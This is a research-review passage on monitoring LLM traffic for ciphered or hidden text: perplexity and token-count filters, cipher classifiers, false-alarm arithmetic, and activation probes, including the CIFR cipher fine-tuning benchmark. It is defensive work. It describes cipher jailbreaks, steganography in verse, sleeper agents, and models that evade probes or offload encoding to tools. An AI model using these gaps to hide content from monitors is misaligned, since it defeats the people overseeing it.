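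A version that uses less compute replaces the language model with a table of how often each token follows any other. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that such a filter passed 99.9% of 27,630 ordinary prompts.

Zychlinski and Kainan compared perplexity with characters per token on their own data, using three small language models to compute the perplexity. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate plain prompts from disguised ones, but combining it with characters per token did.

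This is probably because perplexity is an average per token. Suppose that every letter of a ciphertext is its own token, and that the model can do no better than guess among 26 letters. The perplexity is then 26. Ordinary English can have a perplexity that high too, because each token is often a whole word and many words could come next. The difference shows up per character:

bits per character = log₂(perplexity) / characters per token

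The ciphertext has 4.7 bits per character, while English with the same perplexity and 4.8 characters per token has about 1. Perplexity and characters per token together therefore provide information that perplexity alone does not.

Perplexity has another weakness when the monitor checks replies. Google's report points out that a model already computes the necessary probabilities as it generates text, so the filter might need no extra computation. But a model that enciphers reliably gives the correct next letter a high probability, so its ciphertext should have a low perplexity when scored with those probabilities. The monitor therefore needs a separate model that hasn't been given the key, and running it takes extra computation.

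### What the characters-per-token test left out

The five disguises include only one classical substitution cipher, the Caesar shift, and no polyalphabetic cipher. This gap may not matter much. A tokenizer is no more likely to have tokens for Vigenère text than for Caesar text, so it should split both into short pieces. Detection is less certain for transpositions. Of the five disguises, reversed text was detected least accurately, and a method that leaves larger parts of each word intact should be even harder to detect.

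Zychlinski and Kainan also tested English prompts rather than the replies that an output monitor reads. Prompts are often a few plain sentences, while replies may contain pages of code, tables and data.

The test also did not include an opponent who knows about the filter and adapts to it. The evidence from other defences is mixed. Jain and colleagues found that the 2023 optimisation program could not make its strings both predictable and effective. Google optimised three kinds of attack against each of eight defences, and in 16 of the 24 combinations the optimised attacks did at least as well as attacks prepared without the defence. None of these experiments involved ciphers, but they are a reason not to assume that a filter with 99% accuracy on fixed examples would be as accurate against an opponent who can try again.

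### Naming the cipher

The method for deciphering a flagged text depends on the cipher, which small classifiers can learn to recognise from examples. In *CipherSniffer*, Artley and Mehdiyev (2023) trained several classifiers on 50,000 news summaries, some in plain text and others enciphered by simple substitution or one of four rearrangements. The best classifier correctly labelled 99.0% of 2,500 new texts. Its accuracy was lowest on reversed text, at 90.7%.

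That classifier recognised every plain text as plain, but the test contained only about 417 of them. With no errors in 417 texts, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.7% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers had also removed every word that contained anything other than plain letters, so the summaries lacked the numbers and symbols most likely to cause false alarms.

The task gets harder as the number of ciphers grows. *Enhancing Classical Cipher Type Detection* (Bastian, Esslinger and colleagues, conference paper, June 2025) compared language models with a trained system called the Neural Cipher Identifier (NCID). The 61 possible labels were 55 classical ciphers, five cipher machines from the Second World War era and plain text. NCID combines several classifiers. Some use statistics such as letter frequencies and the index of coincidence, and others learn directly from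 raw ciphertext. The language models' prompts included worked explanations and sample ciphertexts. The table gives the best result for each model.

| Task | NCID | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of 61 types | 75.8% | 19.3% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Name one of 12 groups | 93.5% | 58.3% | 53.3% | 8.3% |

The comparison isn't quite even. NCID worked on texts of 100 to 1,000 characters, while the language models had only 100. However, Bastian and colleagues represented each of the 12 groups by a single cipher when they tested the language models, whereas NCID had to handle all 61 types. The language models' group scores are also based on just 60 texts each. Still, the gap on 61 types is much too wide for these differences to explain easily. NCID also takes only a fraction of a second per text.

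Identifying a cipher's group is often enough for a monitor, since similar ciphers are solved by similar methods. Unfamiliar ciphers are a bigger problem. Bastian and colleagues note that a trained classifier can choose only among the types it has learned, so it mislabels any other cipher.

*ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions* (Ibrahim and Salama, 2026) also found that a small trained classifier beat language models, but on modern encryption. The files used seven methods, including AES, RSA and ML-KEM, a newer standard meant to resist quantum computers. Three language models averaged 71.7% accuracy when given a filename that contained the answer and 30.8% without the filename, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 69.2% using statistics computed from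 the files.

The random forest may have been close to the highest accuracy possible. Nobody without the key should be able to distinguish the two versions of AES in the test from each other, or DES from triple DES. A classifier that got everything else right and guessed within each of those pairs would score five out of seven on average, or 71.4%.

These results have limited relevance to pen-and-paper ciphers. Modern ciphertext has almost no letter statistics, and the random forest relied mostly on file sizes. For example, AES in the tested mode produces whole blocks of 16 bytes, while DES produces blocks of 8. The comparison also favoured the random forest, which learned from thousands of labelled files, while the language models had to read raw ciphertext.

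A monitor can, however, give its language model tools for analyzing ciphertext. In Ibrahim and Salama's study, an agent with tools for measuring files reached 41.3% without the filename. It could presumably have done better on classical ciphers by running a trained classifier such as NCID.

### Ten ciphertexts in a million

Accuracy on a balanced test doesn't reveal how many of a monitor's alarms will be real. That depends on how common ciphertext is. Let r be the share of texts that are enciphered, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged text is really enciphered is

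P(enciphered | flagged) = rs / [rs + (1 − r)f]

Suppose 10 replies in a million are enciphered and the filter catches all of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the lowest implied by the characters-per-token results, it would also flag about 4,000 harmless replies, so only about one in 400 flagged replies would be enciphered.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other filters. Their false-positive rates come from different collections of text, so the table is not a ranking. The calculation also assumes that each filter would catch every ciphertext, which overstates how well the perplexity filters work.

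| Filter | Harmless texts flagged | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity in ten-token windows | 8.9% | 89,000 | 0.01% |
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 6.3% | 63,000 | 0.02% |
| Characters per token, Gemma 3 | 1.2% | 12,000 | 0.08% |
| Perplexity, as Google set it | 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Characters per token, Llama 3.2 | 0.4% | 4,000 | 0.25% |
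| Table of token pairs | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a developer would need to test about 300,000 harmless texts without a single false alarm. That is about 15 times the number of plain prompts Zychlinski and Kainan used.

The figure of 10 in a million is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If 1,000 replies in a million were enciphered, about one in five of the replies the same filter flagged would be enciphered. The filter would therefore be more useful on accounts that an operator already suspects than on all traffic. Jain and colleagues similarly propose using perplexity as part of a wider effort to identify malicious users.

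### Harmless text that looks enciphered

Real replies could produce a higher false-positive rate than the test prompts did. Program code breaks into short tokens at brackets, operators and abbreviated names. A hash, a fingerprint that software computes from a file, is often a string of 64 random-looking digits and letters. Serial numbers, passwords and DNA sequences also look strange. Google's report lists code, web addresses and mathematics as naturally high in perplexity, and warns that a single threshold may not suit every topic.

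If one reply in ten contained such material and the filter flagged a fifth of those, it would raise 20,000 false alarms per million replies, five times the earlier figure. An operator could reduce the number by exempting code blocks or strings formatted like hashes, but each exemption leaves some text unchecked.

Less common languages cause a different problem because they need more tokens for the same content. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that Māori needs 2.33 times as many tokens as English, Scottish Gaelic 2.41 times and Sesotho 2.20 times. Measured in characters, translations into nearly all the languages in the study are between 0.9 and 1.3 times as long as the English. If English averages 4.5 characters per token, Māori therefore averages between 1.7 and 2.5. Even 2.5 is below all four thresholds for the characters-per-token filter, so the filter would probably flag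 most ordinary Māori.

The GPT-2 fix doesn't solve this, because these languages use the Latin alphabet. The problem also affects Hungarian, which the study classes as high-resource but which needs 2.13 times as many tokens as English.

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured 20 African languages and found that all of them took more tokens per word than English with every tokenizer tested. Those written in the Latin alphabet mostly needed 1.4 to 2.8 times as many. Newer tokenizers narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Without an adjustment for language, a filter of this kind would most affect people whose languages the models already serve badly. Identifying the language first would help, since a suitable threshold could then be applied to Māori, for example, but this would be less reliable on short passages and on text that mixes languages.

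### A second, costlier check

The usual way to handle so many false alarms is to use the filter as a first screen and then check flagged texts more thoroughly, much like the two-stage classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested. In the example above, the first screen passes on about 4,010 replies per million. If the second check keeps nine of the 10 real ciphertexts and clears 99% of the harmless replies, about 49 replies remain, few enough for a person to read.

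The second check should try to decode the text with standard decoding and solving programs. Another statistical test would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes, because a hash looks random by any measure. If a program produces sensible language, an ordinary harm classifier can check the result. The monitor would then block dangerous instructions without also blocking a harmless Base64 attachment or ROT13 puzzle.

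Some texts will remain unsolved. They may be hashes, passwords or compressed data, or ciphertext that is too short or too difficult. For simple substitution, no solver can reliably recover a message shorter than the unicity distance, which is about 28 letters. The operator has to judge unsolved texts from their context. A 64-digit hash is normal in an answer about checking a software download but would be odd in a conversation about laboratory methods.

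Because the first screen flags so few texts, the second check can use a lot of compute on each one. If checking a flagged reply took as much compute as writing it, the second check would add only 0.4% to the total. At the extreme, spending the 176,000 tokens that Claude Fable 5.1 needed for the Cyphral Distich on each of the 4,010 flagged replies would take about 706 million tokens, or roughly 700 for each of the million original replies. That could double the cost of running a chatbot whose answers average a few hundred tokens, so it would make sense only for the few texts that ordinary programs could not solve.

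### Whether detection scales

Counting tokens takes hardly any compute, so the problem with high traffic is mainly false alarms. At a billion replies, the rates assumed above would give 10,000 real ciphertexts and 4 million false alarms. The proportion is the same as before, but more traffic means more people are needed to review the remaining alarms. This kind of filter can therefore work at scale as a first screen, but it isn't accurate enough to block replies on its own.

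The variety of ciphers is less of a problem for detecting enciphered text than for deciphering it. The characters-per-token filter needs no examples of a cipher, because it detects departures from ordinary text. It should therefore work on many untested ciphers, as long as they scramble letters thoroughly. A classifier such as NCID has to be trained on each cipher type in advance, and a solver needs a suitable method for each one. An operator facing an invented cipher would probably notice that the text was abnormal long before being able to read it.

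A more capable model cannot lower the token count of a given ciphertext, which depends on the tokenizer. Perplexity is less stable, because a model that is better at following ciphers may also be better at predicting them. Better models should also improve the second check, as the 2026 work on historical ciphers suggests, but they can follow a wider range of rules for disguising text, including rules that produce ordinary words.

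Letter counts, token counts and perplexity cannot reliably flag a message hidden in ordinary-looking text. If all three are normal, any threshold strict enough to catch the message would also flag harmless prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a related result with fluent attack prompts, in which a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 texts at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks.

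## Experiments on activations: detecting harm behind a cipher

Letter counts, token counts and perplexity all measure how unusual a text looks. An activation probe works on the model's activations, so in principle it could detect a harmful request whatever the text looks like. To answer an enciphered question usefully, a model has to represent the question's meaning somewhere in those activations. The logit lens found English words inside a model that was writing ROT13, which gives some support for this. But a monitor has to detect whether the request as a whole is harmful, and single words are not enough for that.

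### The mathematics of a probe

For each token t, a linear probe computes a score and converts it into a probability:

z(t) = w · ψ(t) + b

p(t) = σ(z(t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and ψ(t) is the list of activations at token t, from one layer or several joined end to end. The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns a score of 0 into 50%, 2 into 88% and −2 into 12%.

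Training finds values of w and b that keep the following loss small across many labelled examples:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text, so the loss is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. The language model's weights stay fixed.

Geometrically, w is a direction in a space with one dimension for each activation. The probe measures how far the activations extend in that direction and ignores everything at right angles to it.

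Probes need very little compute because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### The CIFR benchmark

Some companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data. Checking that data is not enough, because a content filter may miss harmful examples written in cipher. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) to test monitors that work after fine-tuning. Its evaluation set covers seven harmful and six benign fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 70B. Each harmful fine-tune produced a model that answered harmful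 requests in one cipher. The benign ones covered general chat, protein science and imitation of stronger models, to check that a monitor would not wrongly flag honest customers' models.

The seven ciphers were three scrambled alphabets, two codes that turn letters into numbers, and two steganographic methods that hide a message's words in lines of verse. The researchers trained their probe on four of them, held out the other three, and used separate prompts for training and testing.

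The experiments compared three kinds of monitor. The trusted monitor was a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024. The customer could not have tampered with it, but it had not been trained on the cipher. The self-judging monitor was the fine-tuned model itself, which could read the cipher but had been trained on the attacker's data. The third was a linear probe on the fine-tuned model's last-token activations at layer 32 of 80. The table shows the percentage of enciphered harmful requests that each monitor detected.

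| Cipher | Trusted model | Self-judging model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled alphabet, first | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Scrambled alphabet, second | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Scrambled alphabet, third (held out) | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| Character codes | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Polybius (held out) | 100 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Words in verse, first method | 45.8 | 87.4 | 100 |
| Words in verse, second method (held out) | 80.7 | 88.5 | 99.3 |
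| Average | 89.5 | 96.4 | 99.4 |

A standard moderation filter from OpenAI detected practically nothing in any of the seven.

The probe's advantage comes entirely from the two verse methods. On the other five ciphers, the trusted model caught everything, while the probe missed 3.2% of requests in the held-out alphabet. The trusted model probably didn't need to decode them. It had been instructed to look for encoded content and to answer "unsafe" if in doubt, and scrambled letters are easier to recognize as encoded than verse is.

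Youstra and colleagues plot false-positive rates at different thresholds and describe the probe's as "low to moderate". On seven sets of requests without ciphers, the probe's accuracy was between 99.6% and 100%, compared with 86.0% to 99.9% for the self-judging model and 83.0% to 99.7% for the trusted model. These sets seem to mix ordinary requests with openly harmful ones, so the accuracy figures count both false alarms and missed harmful requests. If half the requests in a set were harmless, 99.6% accuracy could mean a false-positive rate of up to 0.8%, or 8,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

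The researchers also tried a toy version of RSA and an autokey cipher, a polyalphabetic cipher in which the message itself extends the key. They dropped both because the fine-tuned model could not produce harmful text in them. That failure is reassuring about Llama 3.1 70B, but dropping the ciphers left the benchmark without a polyalphabetic one. Newer models may not have this limitation, since GPT-5 enciphered single words in Vigenère almost perfectly in tests by Gross and colleagues. The held-out family was also not entirely new, because Polybius replaces each letter with a number, much like the character codes in the training data.

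### Harm or just ciphertext?

Every enciphered request in CIFR counts as harmful, so a probe that recognised only ciphertext, or the traces of cipher training, would have scored just as well. A probe trained on plain text alone did poorly on new ciphers, and adding one cipher family to its training data improved it greatly. Youstra and colleagues conclude that the probe learned a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the cipher, but a probe that had only learned what ciphertext looks like would have improved in the same way.

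*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing control. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for plain text, then applied them without retraining to enciphered conversations about biology, once with the original model and once after teaching it the cipher. The table gives their main probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%.

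| Cipher | Before the model learned it | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled alphabet | 61.5% | 98.7% |
| Polybius | 61.5% | 97.1% |
| Character codes | 61.3% | 98.0% |
| Swapped neighbouring letters | 64.2% | 98.9% |
| Other transposition | 62.0% | 98.8% |

The probe scored 99.9% on plain text. Teaching the model the cipher should have made little difference if the probe had been responding to the appearance of the ciphertext. The experiment is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect harmful meaning behind a cipher, and it extends the result to transposition ciphers, which CIFR didn't include.

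An AUROC near 99% can still mean many missed attacks at the low false-positive rates that a company needs. If the scores of harmless and harmful texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 98.7% corresponds to catching about 80% of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 53% at 0.1%. The plain-text AUROC of 99.9% would correspond to 98% and 90%. The cipher therefore weakens the probe more than the small drop in AUROC suggests.

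In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) measured how strongly each model's activations pointed in a direction that separates sensitive requests from ordinary ones. When models had to learn a substitution cipher from examples in the prompt, this signal fell by 66% in Qwen3-8B, which was tested on politically sensitive questions. It fell by 70% in Gemma-2-2B and 88% in Phi-4-mini, which were tested on harmful requests. The models mostly treated the enciphered prompts as puzzles to decode and did not refuse.

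The timing of the signal may explain why. In Phi-4-mini, refusal normally starts at layer 13, where enciphered requests looked like harmless ones. The signal rose above the harmless level only in later layers, around 24 to 29, too late to affect the component that starts the refusal. When Frank took that component's activation from the plain-text version of each request and copied it into the enciphered run, the model refused 58 of 120 enciphered requests, up from none. He leaves open whether the later signal reflects the meaning of the request or just the processing of a cipher.

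The two studies are compatible, because He and colleagues gave the model 1,000 steps of training in each cipher, while Frank's models had only just encountered theirs. A probe probably works about as well as the model reads the cipher. This helps defenders, because a model that can't read a request is unlikely to give a dangerous answer to it. Detection is harder when a model understands the cipher only partly, but enough to give a useful answer, and the signal is weak or appears late. Probing several layers should help in those cases. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results from a probe on every layer, though they did not test this on ciphers separately.

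### Averaging over a window of tokens

The sliding window that Cunningham and colleagues use in training covers the last 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − 15)] / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2. A score of 8 alone would mean a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of all 16 scores is −1.375, which means about 20%.

Training is complicated because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe must give a verdict at every token. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph. To avoid this, the researchers weight the loss at each position by

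weight(t) = e^(z̄(t)) / [sum of e^(z̄) over all positions]

Positions with low probe scores then get very little weight, so the probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, as it should, because one alarm is enough to stop a reply. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best.

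In live use, the system keeps a moving average that needs only one stored number:

ẑ(t) = γz(t) + (1 − γ)ẑ(t − 1)

He and colleagues use γ = 0.1, so a token's influence halves about every 6.6 tokens. Larger values made that influence fade faster and worsened detection in their tests. They also changed the training so that the eight highest-scoring windows count together, which makes one dangerous-sounding word in a harmless conversation less likely to raise an alarm. The method still has trouble with long, technical but harmless discussions, and most of their probes raised false alarms over advice about a computer game in which the player spreads a virus.

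Averaging over too much text causes the opposite problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes tests on requests for help with hacking, some inside prompts of around 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because 1,000 harmful tokens make up about 0.1% of that average. A probe that used the highest single-token scores missed none but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a probe that takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest, which missed 3% and flagged 1.2%. A short enciphered request at the end of a long document would presumably cause the same problem.

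### Why probes and text classifiers catch different things

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 against about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, only slightly more than against a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the exchanges less similarly than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

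The likely reason is that each text classifier must interpret an exchange with its own abilities, while the probe relies on the abilities of the model it monitors. This difference should matter a great deal for ciphers. Haiku 4.5 decodes them poorly, but a stronger model that writes an enciphered reply must represent what it is writing, and its probe can use that representation. As models get better at ciphers, their probes should also improve, without a larger monitor.

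The red-teaming data combined many kinds of attack, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from ciphers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifier did.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, which then contributes to the decision:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A classifier that can't read a cipher could weaken a correct alarm from the probe. If the probe scored 4 and the classifier scored −4, the final score would be only 0.4, which might not be enough to block the reply. But the classifier also sees the prompt, and may recognise the instructions that set up the cipher.

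### Where probes fall short

Only someone with access to a model's activations can run a probe. The company that operates the model has that access, as does anyone who downloads an open model, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts does not. Each new base model needs its own probe, because the weights in w fit one model's activations, but CIFR shows that one probe can work across many fine-tunes of the same base model.

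High benchmark scores can also overstate how well a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject. CIFR takes its harmful test requests from AdvBench, a public collection of openly harmful instructions. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that probes can separate AdvBench from ordinary requests very well and still fail on closer comparisons, such as using malware versus analysing it after an attack. With its threshold unchanged, a probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with more than 98% accuracy on data similar to their training data lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. A harmless enciphered message about chemistry would be hard to classify because it is close in subject to harmful requests and the cipher makes it unlike the training data.

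Youstra and colleagues trained a probe to detect harm, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process 500 times. Detection was nearly perfect for the first 100 directions and better than chance until about the 300th. This redundancy makes harm difficult to erase from the activations, but a single probe could miss harm that appears in another direction. The number of directions may be inflated, since ciphertext differs from English in many ways unrelated to harm.

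To check that the directions affected behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activations. Large changes broke down its refusal of a harmful request. In their examples, though, this happened whether they added or subtracted the first direction, so the test may show only that a strong disturbance weakens refusals.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared a harm probe's direction with the direction linked to refusal. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For random directions in d dimensions, its average absolute value is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.0125 when d is 4,096. The cosine was below 0.04 in six of seven models and indistinguishable from chance in five. An attack that suppresses refusal may therefore leave a harm probe working, but a monitor that measures only the refusal direction could miss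 harmful text.

### Models that hide something themselves

A model that enciphers its own plans may do so without any harmful request, so a probe would have to detect its intentions. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) gave an early reason for optimism. Sleeper agents are models trained to behave normally until a hidden trigger appears. Linear probes predicted with an AUROC above 99% when these models would misbehave, although the probes' training examples contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour.

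*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) later found an exception by comparing two equally hostile models, one that concealed its hostility and one that had learned to justify it. The probes detected the first, but the second looked much like an honest model. A deception probe may therefore miss a hostile model whose activations show no sign of deception.

A probe can also misclassify attacks when an agent uses tools. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a probe that had learned to recognise when a model encodes data in its own text. In 126 agent scenarios, attacks in which the model left the encoding to a tool scored 0.11 on average, while harmless tasks scored 0.62. The attacks looked safer because the model did less of the encoding itself. A developer who knew about this reversal could still use the scores, but the original threshold would mostly flag harmless tasks.

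Probes have had mixed success at detecting steganography. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026), probes recovered the hidden bits from the last layer of fine-tuned models with 95% to 100% accuracy, compared with about 60% in the original models, though the separation was less clear for one fully fine-tuned model. But *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reports that neither a linear probe nor a small neural-network probe flagged any of five models trained both to hide a secret and to evade the linear probe. Youstra and colleagues did not test their probe against adaptive attackers or on signals encoded in the choice between two equally harmless phrasings, where a probe for harm may have nothing to detect.

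### Checking what the training taught

A company that offers fine-tuning can also look for a hidden cipher before anyone uses the fine-tuned model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for a readable prompt with much the same effect on a model as the fine-tuning data. The researchers tested it on harmful data enciphered with four ciphers, including one that hides words in verse. The recovered prompts described the harmful instructions in readable language and often stated them outright, so an ordinary filter could flag them.

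*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small add-on that makes a model report what it has learned. The researchers tested it on nine models with harmful cipher fine-tunes, although its training had included no enciphered text. In 57.8% of tests, at least one of the five most likely behaviours it reported was correct, and it identified the hidden behaviour at least once in seven of the nine models. A company that ran the check once per model would therefore miss about four in ten of these fine-tunes.
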